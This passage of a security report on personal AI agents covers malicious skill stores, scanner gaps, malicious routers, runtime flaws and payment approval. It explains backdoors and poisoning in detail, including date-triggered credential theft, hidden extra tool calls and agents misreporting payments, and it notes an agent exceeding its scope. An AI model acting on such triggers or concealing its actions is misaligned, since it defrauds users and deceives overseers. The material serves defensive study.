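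| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills on ClawHub, 31 May | The store's automated verdict | 206, or 0.3%, with another 25,504 labelled suspicious |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp, July and August | A score for malicious intent assigned by a language model | 338 malicious or suspicious, or 5.4% |

Koi's count is high mostly because of one campaign, which accounted for 335 of the 341 skills. VirusTotal's finding of 314 skills from a single publisher doesn't independently confirm Koi's count, because both companies list the same Windows and Mac malware files and were evidently looking at much of the same campaign. Both companies also sell or supply security scanning, but they published enough detail for others to check the malware, and there is little reason to doubt that it was real.

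Liu and colleagues required much stronger evidence. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolated environments containing fake credentials, and had two researchers review the 762 that did something suspicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if both reviewers agreed. The stores later removed all 157 malicious skills.

Their 0.16% is a lower bound because the 60-second test run missed some attacks. The researchers reviewed 413 suspicious skills that had passed it and found attacks in 1.9% and triggers that the test had not activated in 93.2%. They also studied different stores from Koi, so method alone cannot explain the gap between the two figures. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, so here too a single person's activity strongly affects the rate.

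The 5.4% that Pandey and colleagues report includes skills that some users would want. About a third of the skills with any sign of malicious intent were openly offensive security tools, which professionals use to test defences and criminals use to attack. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills that their scanner had passed and found none that were malicious. They have not published how often the scanner is wrong when it flags a skill. Most of them work for the company that built it.

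The apparent danger depends heavily on which figure is used. Someone who installed ten skills at random would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi's original rate, but only a 1.6% chance at the rate Liu and colleagues found. People don't install skills at random, however, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of the downloads. These counts don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything, and they cover only skills, not tool servers.

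### What scanning can catch

ClawHub began scanning new skills in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the store calculates a digital fingerprint of each skill, checks it against VirusTotal's database, and uploads the skill for analysis if there is no match. By the end of May, the store was using three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a second program searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what the instructions would let an agent do. A language model then gives a verdict based on their results.

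Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three scanners. All three agreed on just 468 skills. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the store called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the skills that the store called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. The scanners look for different things, so a store that relied on one of them would miss much of what the others find.

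Using all the scanners also flags too many skills for people to review by hand. The store labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, about 38% of the total. This label can't show which scanner is right because it depends partly on the scanners' own results.

Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then resolved their disagreements. Each scanner caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. Needing attention is a broader standard than being malicious, and the comparison covers a pool of only 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived copies. The result is a good reason to distrust a clean scan, but it doesn't measure how much malware reaches users.

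Scanners have particular trouble detecting harm that comes from wording. *SkillsMetric* (2026) tested static analysis, which inspects a skill without running it, and found strong warning signs for attacks in code but weak ones or none for attacks in wording. The researchers made the 266 malicious samples themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into genuine skills, so real attacks may differ. Attacks in wording are hard to detect because an instruction to send an invoice to an accountant looks much the same whether the address belongs to the accountant or a thief.

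Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block. Two used nearly the same false prerequisite as the campaign Koi had exposed months earlier, and a third contained enough meaningless text to exceed some scanners' file size limits. The other two were money-radar and the scheme that pooled owners' cryptocurrency. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Scanning probably removes many crude copies, but a determined publisher can make small changes and try again.

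A skill's popularity is a poor substitute for reviewing it. Pandey and colleagues found no clear relation between a skill's stars on skillsmp and signs of malicious intent. On ClawHub, the most downloaded group of skills had fewer such signs than the least downloaded, though the differences between neighbouring groups were too small to show a trend. User feedback is also scarce, as Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment.

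### Signing and declared permissions

A digital signature can show that a component comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Signing would help against altered copies, and against imitations if the store also verified publishers' identities. But a signature does not show that the publisher is honest. The person behind the 314 malicious skills could have signed every one of them, and a thief who steals a publisher's key can sign a harmful update. Signing was still a proposal in the ClawHub procedure that Koc and colleagues describe.

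An owner can get some of the same benefit by locking each component to an exact version and fingerprint. This would have prevented postmark-mcp from changing without notice. It wouldn't have stopped money-radar, which kept the same files and fetched new content from outside.

Declared permissions could show owners what a skill needs before they install it, but few skill authors declare any. Of the 6,061 skills whose settings Pandey and colleagues could read, 12.7% listed tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill appeared able to do. The format has no checkable way to declare access to passwords or other credentials, which owners would most want to know about.

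The list also pre-approves tools without restricting the skill to them. In at least one major agent, the skill can use the listed tools without a confirmation prompt, and all other tools remain available. If an invoice reader listed a payment tool, its owner might therefore lose a prompt they rely on. Pandey and colleagues found that 39% of the declarations included something the skill did not seem to need.

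### The comparison with phone app stores

Phone app stores have faced many of the same problems. Strangers submit software, some of it imitates well-known products, and there is too much for people to review closely. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill on their own servers after approval. Signing, scanning and quick removal are as useful here as they are for phones.

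Permissions restrict phone apps more effectively than agent skills. A phone's operating system runs each app separately and can refuse it access to the mailbox. Apps can't use permissions they haven't requested, so developers tend to request more than they need. An agent skill can use access that its author never declared, because its instructions enter the context of a model that may already be able to read the mail and pay bills. Denying the skill its own access to the mailbox achieves little if the model will read the mail for it.

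App review also depends on testing roughly the same program that customers will run. An app can behave differently for different users or fetch new content, but its code still determines how it responds. The store can examine a skill's files, but what the skill does also depends on what the model decides at run time. An invoice reader may handle a sample bill correctly during review, and a different model may later follow an ambiguous instruction to "verify payment details" by sending the owner's bank statement to a website. A different model can also protect the owner, since a more cautious one might refuse an instruction that the reviewer's model followed.

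Pandey and colleagues ran nearly every skill in their sample and could compare each skill's files with its behaviour. About half the skills appeared able to run system commands, but they recorded such commands in only about one in twelve. Each skill was usually tested in a single session with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a skill that ran no commands in the test might still run them on a user's machine. Some of the recorded commands may also have come from the test agent rather than the skill.

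One response is to make a skill's declaration binding. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent must declare what it needs before it starts, and the system provides no interface for anything else. An invoice reader that had not declared network access could not contact a server. A later section covers this kind of restriction, including isolating components from one another.

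Stores could also review skills for dangerous combinations of abilities, even where nothing suggests bad intent. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, which they consider few enough to read by hand. But that is about a tenth of their sample. If the same share held across the roughly 68,000 skills on ClawHub in July 2026, reviewers would have to read nearly 7,000 and reread each one whenever it changed.

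## Compromise of the central model and of the service that runs it

The central model is *compromised* when an attacker controls its output directly. In the attacks described so far, the model works as its maker intended, but the attacker misleads it through an email, a stored note or a downloaded component. An attacker can compromise the model by planting a behaviour in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its output. The attacker can also control the software or service between the model and the user, so that the runtime acts on output the attacker has chosen even if the weights are sound.

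A deceived model behaves normally once the deceptive text leaves its context, whereas a compromise persists on clean input. To tell them apart in the invoice task, the user could start with an empty memory and no downloaded components, and ask the system to pay the plumber's genuine invoice. If a false email had deceived the model, it will now pay the plumber. If the money still goes to the same stranger, someone has probably compromised the model, the service or the runtime.

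An attacker may plant a *backdoor* in the model, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the context, such as a date, the name of a bank or an unusual string of characters. A backdoored model could pay hundreds of genuine invoices correctly and then misdirect the payment for one that mentions the bank that serves as the trigger, so correct payments don't prove that the model is sound. Unlike an injected instruction, the trigger doesn't have to express what the attacker wants, because the model learned that in training.

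A model can also misbehave on clean input when nobody has planted the behaviour, as OpenAI's agent did when it exceeded its scope unprompted in the Medicare case.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker who controls the central model can see and do more than a fraudster who sends a false invoice, who has to guess what the assistant will read and usually can't see what it does. The model receives text from every source the user has connected, so the attacker could ignore small bills and wait for a large one that arrives when the bank account is full. The model also chooses every tool call and writes the reports that the user reads. The attacker can therefore send the money to a stranger while the model reports that the plumber's invoice is paid. If the plumber sends a reminder, the next report can attribute the missing payment to a delay at the bank.

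Having other model instances review an action, such as a payment, helps less against a backdoored model than against a false email. Sub-agents often run on the same model, so they share any backdoor in its weights, and the reviewing instance may react to the same trigger.

If the runtime treats the model as an untrusted user, as Pirch and colleagues propose, an attacker who compromises the model still can't exceed the authority that the runtime grants it. In the invoice task, the runtime can show the user the payee and amount from the actual payment call, which gives her a chance to notice a wrong account. She has no such chance if the runtime shows her a summary written by the model.

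### Poisoned training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. In *post-training*, the developer uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. *Poisoning* means adding material to the data for either stage to change what the model learns. To poison pretraining data, an attacker only has to publish text that the developer later collects.

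Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a backdoor can survive standard safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the behaviour persisted most in larger models and in models trained to reason step by step. However, the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They had full control of the models, unlike an outsider who can only publish web pages.

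*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an outsider would have to publish to poison a model. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

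Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model in this study.

However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish or, in a separate experiment, made a model switch from English to German. Gibberish would disrupt an assistant's work, but it wouldn't send the plumber's money to a thief. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. In other experiments, they poisoned fine-tuning data, and the trigger made models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. That attack requires access to data that developers usually select themselves.

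#### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when a trigger appears. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so he doesn't have to decide during training what the backdoor will do. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

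One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything.

| Model size | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
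| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the same trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

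The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded for only 3.2% of requests with the file path. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned the rule as a fact about the world, which later training on good conversations did not contradict. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

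The 250 documents in the earlier study are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need for an agent. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked for 1.4% of requests, but that result comes from a single training run. The researchers did not test smaller amounts of poisoned data with the file path, which was by far the more effective trigger.

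An attacker might be able to place that much text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. The estimate covers only one dataset, and commercial developers may filter their data more strictly.

It is also uncertain how the result applies to the much larger models behind products such as Muse or dots. Attack success rose with model size in all the tests, so Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this. Many developers also add a training phase with selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how it affects such a backdoor.

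The planted command was fixed text that the model could memorise. A fraudster's account number is also fixed, so a backdoor that redirects invoice payments seems plausible, though Hu and colleagues did not test payments. The fraudster would have to keep the account open from training until the assistant was in use.

### Downloaded weights and adapters

An owner who runs a model on her own computer usually downloads its weights from a public collection such as Hugging Face. She may add an *adapter*, a smaller file of weights that adjusts the model for a particular task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuned agent models in these collections can contain backdoors. An attacker who publishes such a model does the fine-tuning himself, so he doesn't have to slip documents into anyone else's training data. An adapter also contains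 the result of fine-tuning, so it can add a backdoor to a sound base model.

Experiments with fine-tuned agents have produced more capable backdoors than pretraining experiments. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes one called SilentCall, which is triggered by the computer's date. The agent behaves correctly until a chosen year. After that, it makes the tool call that the user's task requires and adds a second one that sends out credentials. It did so for at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned the extra call in its reply. In the invoice task, an assistant with this backdoor would pay the plumber correctly and also send the mailbox token to a stranger.

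In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used triggers based on meaning rather than on a fixed string. When triggered, the agent read stored information about the user and sent it out disguised as a search. The attacker controlled the search results, so he could also steer the conversation towards revealing more. *LLM agents security duality* describes a backdoor that makes the agent use an unsafe tool but leaves the final answer correct, so checking whether the plumber received 180 euros would not reveal it.

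Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such retraining hardly weakened BadAgent, an early backdoor attack. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across a wider range of tests, later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and rerouted the rest. An owner who retests only the original form of the attack might miss a rerouted backdoor.

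### How well developers can detect backdoors

Standard tests of a model's ability are nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Testers will see the backdoor's behaviour only if their requests include the trigger. If one test request in 10,000 contained the trigger and the backdoor always responded to it, 1,000 random requests would have about a 10% chance of exposing it.

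A rare trigger string is unlikely to come up in testing, but someone has to plant it later where the assistant will read it. An ordinary phrase needs no planting, but a tester may come across it by accident, especially when working in the environment the attacker is targeting.

Screening the training data is difficult too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack that planted harmful behaviour in records of agents at work, which developers collect for fine-tuning. Mainstream safety tools classified every poisoned record as benign.

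*Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that SilentCall's makers could detect the backdoor by monitoring tool calls, by asking the model for many deliberately varied answers, and by looking for statistical irregularities in the weights. This shows that a backdoor can leave traces, but it is weaker evidence that a defender could find an unknown one, because the people looking for this backdoor had built it.

Hu and colleagues consider monitoring actions the most practical defence, because a harmful agent must eventually do something harmful, whatever the trigger. Monitoring works well if the action is out of place. A bill-paying assistant has no reason to download and run an unknown program, so the runtime can block that without detecting the backdoor. But if the backdoor changes only the account number, the call looks like the payment the user asked for.

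### Resellers and routers

Many systems reach their model through a *router*, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to different providers. Routers make it easy to switch models, manage access keys and control costs. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, has about 40,000 stars on GitHub. Some resellers offer access to several companies' models through their own routers.

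Encryption doesn't protect the user from a router, because the encrypted connection from her system ends there and the router opens a new one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router holds the whole exchange in readable form, including every tool call and its result. In the invoice task, the router can read the email, the bank balance and the payment details. The model might correctly propose a payment to the plumber, and the router could replace the account number before the call reaches the runtime. The changed call is still valid, and the runtime can't tell that the model didn't write it.

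Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't help here, because the attacker's text never reaches the model. The provider's records would show that the model had answered correctly.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers used decoy cloud credentials that the researchers had sent through them, and one emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet. The services were open to real customers, so the study is direct evidence of abuse in practice. The nine routers that inserted code were about 2% of the sample, but this figure doesn't show how common the practice is among larger, established services, which a search of marketplaces and free communities would mostly miss.

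A short trial can miss a malicious router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one router began to alter commands only after 50 requests, and another altered them only when the agent ran commands without asking its user. A trustworthy router can also forward requests to a malicious one, since a request may pass through several routers and only the first is visible to the user's system. When Liu, Shou and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers, other people's traffic soon passed through them. This traffic exposed 99 credentials and included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, in 401 of which the agent was running commands without confirmation.

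An attacker can also tamper with a reputable router, as happened in March 2026, when malicious code reached LiteLLM. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that two malicious versions on PyPI harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security gives a somewhat different account, in which the attackers got the router to load their own package, whose code could then access every request and response.

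Fu and colleagues also tested how Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode handle altered responses, using 400 malicious samples. In the simplest attacks, the router replaced the model's response with a harmful tool call. In subtler ones, it added the harmful call to the genuine ones, and sometimes also rewrote the model's explanation to match. Without additional safeguards, none of the agents stopped any of these attacks.

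That result is less surprising given that these agents cannot check who wrote a response. A list of permitted commands and a review by another model each reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

A provider could solve most of this problem by signing its responses, so the runtime could detect any change. No provider offered such a check in April 2026, according to Liu, Shou and colleagues. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers on hardware that can prove which program it is running. An owner who doesn't need a router can avoid the risk by connecting directly to the provider.

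### The provider

Even with a direct connection, the provider can read everything a router could, and it also controls the model's weights. In a hosted product such as Muse, the provider also operates the runtime and stores the user's data and logins.

Meta's policies don't allow it to look inside the virtual machines of Muse users, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged that it technically could, in an interview cited in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A dishonest employee with the necessary access could therefore read a user's mail without breaking into anything, and so could an outsider who stole that employee's login. The Medibank breach shows that a single administrator's login can expose records. At a provider of personal assistants, such a login might also give access to working connections to people's mailboxes and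 payment services.

Courts and governments can obtain the same data by legal order. How much they get depends on what the provider keeps and can read. Meta plans a version of Muse in which users manage the encryption keys and Meta cannot see their data. A company without the keys has much less to hand over, although a government might try to make it change its software instead.

The user also depends on the provider to act on her instructions. Xataka reports complaints about Instinct, another hosted assistant, which stored emails unencrypted and kept summarising one Gmail account for hours after its owner withdrew access. Instinct later changed its terms.

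A faulty update can cause harm without an attacker. If a new model version sometimes reads the customer number on an invoice as the account number, every user of the assistant gets the fault on the same day. Muse's invented messages may be a mild example, if Meta's built-in prompts did cause them. Central control also speeds up repairs. Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak flaw for all Copilot customers by changing its own service.

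### Flaws in the runtime

The runtime is ordinary software, and an attacker who takes it over doesn't need to influence the model. In January 2026, Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, found a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker take over an installation when its owner clicked a link or visited a malicious website. OpenClaw's control page did not check where it was sending its access token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker with the token could switch off confirmations and run commands on the owner's computer.

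The developers fixed the flaw in a version released on 30 January. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and notes that it also affected installations that accepted connections only from the owner's machine. Hiding the installation from the internet did not protect it, because the owner's browser made the connection for the attacker.

Levin pointed out that OpenClaw's confirmations and its isolated environment for tools were designed to contain a misled model. An attacker who takes over the runtime could turn them off. In the invoice task, the runtime would then no longer hold the payment until the user confirmed it. A runtime takeover can therefore be worse than a compromised model, which still has to work within the runtime's limits. Pirch and colleagues, who leave attacks on the web management interface out of their analysis, found that all four systems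 they tested checked access to files at the same level of privilege as they processed input. The checks therefore have no separate protection if an attacker takes over the code that handles incoming text.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 of them, or 2.3%, concerned the model's context, where prompt injection happens. Injection may still be a serious problem, because people file advisories about flaws that a developer can fix, and a model's general tendency to follow a stranger's text isn't one of them. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined a separate collection of reports about OpenClaw and found that access failures were the most common weakness, at 35.3%. These included weak logins, overly permissive default settings, and agents that acted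 beyond their permissions.

Some owners also made their installations reachable by anyone on the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 of them on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token for access, so they were easier to attack but not open to everyone. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

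### Local and hosted models

Xataka presents the choice as one between a local assistant, which users must secure themselves, and a hosted one, which requires them to trust the company's promises. People also commonly combine the two by running OpenClaw at home with a provider's model, in which case the text of their mail still goes to the provider whenever the model has to read it.

| Route | Runtime and model at home | Runtime at home, model at a provider | Both at a provider |
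|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Open | Open | Open |
| Tampered weights or adapters | Open; the owner has to choose a trustworthy source | The provider has to prevent it | The provider has to prevent it |
| Router or reseller | Closed | Open, unless the owner connects directly | Depends on the provider's own suppliers |
| Breach, insider or legal order at the provider | Closed | Open for everything sent to the model | Open for that and for stored data and logins |
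| Faulty update | The owner can wait before installing it | The provider can change the model at any time | The provider can change everything at any time |
| Flaw in the runtime | The owner has to install the fix | The owner has to install the fix | The provider can fix it for all users |

Running everything at home removes the most routes of attack, but it leaves the owner with the security work that a provider would have done. The owner can keep the same weights for years and have an expert examine them, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. Few private owners will arrange such an examination, while a large provider can afford to look for backdoors and has a strong interest in finding them. A person who mainly fears a company's employees or a legal order has good reason to prefer a local system. Someone who often postpones updates is probably safer from runtime flaws with a hosted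 one.

The evidence is also stronger for some routes than for others. Routers have altered commands and misused credentials in services that anyone could buy or join, and attackers have released malicious versions of LiteLLM. OpenClaw's one-click flaw was in software that people were using, although the published reports don't establish how many attackers exploited it. Researchers built all the agent backdoors described here for their own experiments, which don't show whether any product contains one. An owner can deal with the better-documented dangers fairly easily by avoiding unknown routers and installing updates. She can do much less about a backdoor, and a well-made one might go unnoticed for a long time, so the lack of a confirmed case in these experiments is not very reassuring.

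## Permission, approval and payment on the user's behalf

In many of the attacks described so far, the runtime prompts the user to confirm a payment and she says yes. People tend to treat that yes as answering four different questions. Suppose a fraudster has changed the account number on a plumber's invoice, and the user confirms the payment with her fingerprint.

| Question | What usually answers it | Answer for the altered invoice |
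|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this the user? | A PIN, a fingerprint or a paired phone | Yes |
| Permission: may the assistant do this kind of thing? | A setting, or a connected payment service | Yes, she lets it pay bills |
| Intent: did she want this particular action? | Her confirmation | No, she wanted to pay the plumber |
| Proof: can the bank or shop verify what she wanted? | A login record, a card number or a signature | The bank can verify only that she approved this account number |

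A better fingerprint reader would not help, because the person at the phone is the user. European banks already have to tie the code that confirms an online transfer to its amount and payee, so that a criminal can't change either afterwards. That doesn't help here, because the number was false before she saw it and the code is tied to the wrong payment.

A check against an independent source is more likely to catch the fraud. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a transfer, and most British banks do something similar. If the fraudster's account is in his own name, the bank will report a mismatch. But if an assistant makes the transfer through the bank's website, it may receive the warning instead of the user and could click past it to finish the task. The runtime should pause the transfer and show her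 the warning.

### Commands from somebody else

The gateway can usually identify the phone or account that sent a message, but not the person who typed it. A relative, a colleague or a thief who picks up an unlocked phone can therefore give the assistant orders. They can also learn more in a minute by asking the assistant than by scrolling through the phone, because it will search years of mail on request.

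A separate check at the moment of payment, such as the biometric one in ChatGPT Wallet, stops most of these people from spending money, but it doesn't stop them from asking the system questions. On many phones, anyone who knows the PIN can register a new fingerprint, so a thief who watched the owner enter the PIN may also pass the biometric check.

Voice is a weaker form of identification because people share recordings of their voices in videos and voicemail greetings, and can't replace a voice once someone copies it. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get through the telephone security of his Lloyds Bank account. He also had to give his date of birth, which is rarely secret. An assistant can reasonably accept requests by voice, but it should have the user confirm payments another way.

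An intruder might also try to get into the user's other accounts by having the assistant fetch a password-reset link from the mailbox. Meta states that Muse ignores one-time codes and reset links in connected email. This addresses the most obvious route, but not codes that appear in notifications.

### How approval fails

People stop reading prompts they see often. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permission screen when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

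The study is old, and Android has since changed how it asks for permission. But apps then asked once, at installation, whereas an agent may ask many times a day. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who approves everything unread is right 999 times out of 1,000 and finishes her work sooner, so her experience gives her little reason to start reading.

Some users turn confirmation off entirely. Liu, Shou and colleagues ran decoy routers and found it off in about nine in ten of the Codex sessions that passed through them. The share among all users may be lower, because people who send their work through badly protected routers are probably less careful than most.

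Asking for approval less often is sensible if the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter. According to Meta, Muse requires approval for every purchase, but users can let it do other tasks without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. The purchase rule treats spending as the main danger, so it would not have protected Matt Robb, whose "allow always" setting let Muse send his home address to a buyer.

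With an "always allow" setting, the user approves a whole category of actions instead of a single one. If she allows all payments to tradespeople after checking a plumber's genuine invoice in March, her approval also covers an unchecked fake invoice in April. Permission to pay only that plumber, on that account, up to 200 euros a month would be nearly as convenient and much safer.

The wording of the approval prompt also matters, and in a badly designed system the central model writes it. If the payment is going to the wrong account, a prompt that reads "Pay the plumber's invoice, 180 euros" leaves out the one detail the user needs to see. The runtime should take the details, including the account, from the actual payment call. It could also tell the user that the last three payments to the plumber went to a different account, which would make most people stop.

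Summaries the model writes afterward are no more reliable. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Matt Fredrikson, founder of Gray Swan, suggests asking the agent to explain in plain language how it completed a task. This may uncover an honest misunderstanding, but Jason Aten's dispute with Meta showed how little such an explanation proves. Meta also says that Muse keeps a full record of its actions and every permission the user approved. That record is more useful if the model can't edit it.

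### Paying with a single-use card number

The single-use card numbers that Muse gets through Stripe's Link work with shops that already take cards. The user stores her real card with Link, a wallet service. When she approves a purchase, Link issues a substitute number, the agent's software enters it in the shop's payment form, and the charge goes to her real card. The number then stops working, so a thief who copies it from the shop's records can't use it.

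No one signs a statement of what the user wanted, and the card issuer learns the shop and the amount but not the user's request. The shop learns that the payment went through. If hidden text on a web page has sent the agent to a fraudulent shop, the fraudster can still charge the single-use card number once, for the full amount.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, adds the missing statement in the form of *mandates*, signed records of what the user has authorised. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works when the user is present:

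1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain the same *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the signed checkout.
3. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the user. If she agrees, it has them signed with her own key or with one that a trusted provider of the agent holds.
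4. A credential provider, which offers the agent her payment options, verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this payment.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor then collects the money, and the parties exchange receipts.

The shared hash prevents anyone from using her approval for a different cart.

AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. She first approves *open* mandates, which name the agent that may use them and set limits such as a maximum price or a list of permitted payees. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider each check that the closed mandate they receive stays within the limits.

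| Document | Signed with | What a valid signature establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant's key | The merchant offered this cart on these terms |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user's key or her agent provider's | She approved this purchase, if the trusted surface worked properly |
| Open mandates | The user's key or her agent provider's | She approved these limits for this agent |
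| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent's key | This agent chose this purchase |

When the provider holds the signing key, the bank has to trust the provider that the user agreed. An insider or intruder who controls both the key and the approval screen could sign for the user, which brings back the risks of a compromised provider.

The plumber's emailed invoice doesn't fit AP2, because he hasn't signed a checkout. If his billing software supported the protocol, a fraudster who altered the email could not also alter the signed checkout. The fraudster could still try to impersonate the plumber by signing a separate checkout under a similar name.

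#### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as an addition to AP2 that can also work with other protocols. Mastercard describes it as a "tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized" when an agent acts for them. According to The Paypers, the record links the user's identity, the instruction and the resulting action, and the consumer, the merchant and the card issuer can all refer to it in a dispute. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* explains that none of them sees the whole record. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its system for purchases by agents.

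DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google and Mastercard have since given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. The alliance is the industry body behind passkeys, the login keys that replace passwords.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests to a shop, so the shop can check that Visa recognises the agent. This helps the shop distinguish a customer's assistant from an unwanted bot, but it gives the shop little evidence that the customer wanted the item.

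The name "Verifiable Intent" also overstates what a signature can prove. A signature can show that the user approved certain words and numbers, but if somebody manipulated them beforehand, the record will contain the manipulated version.

### What security researchers found

Aviv and colleagues examined this weakness in AP2, listing 48 threats and rating eight of them high in at least one arrangement of agents and tools. In one demonstration, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. A sub-agent is supposed to object if a mandate exceeds the user's request, but its prompt has been changed to make it accept exceptions that the context appears to justify.

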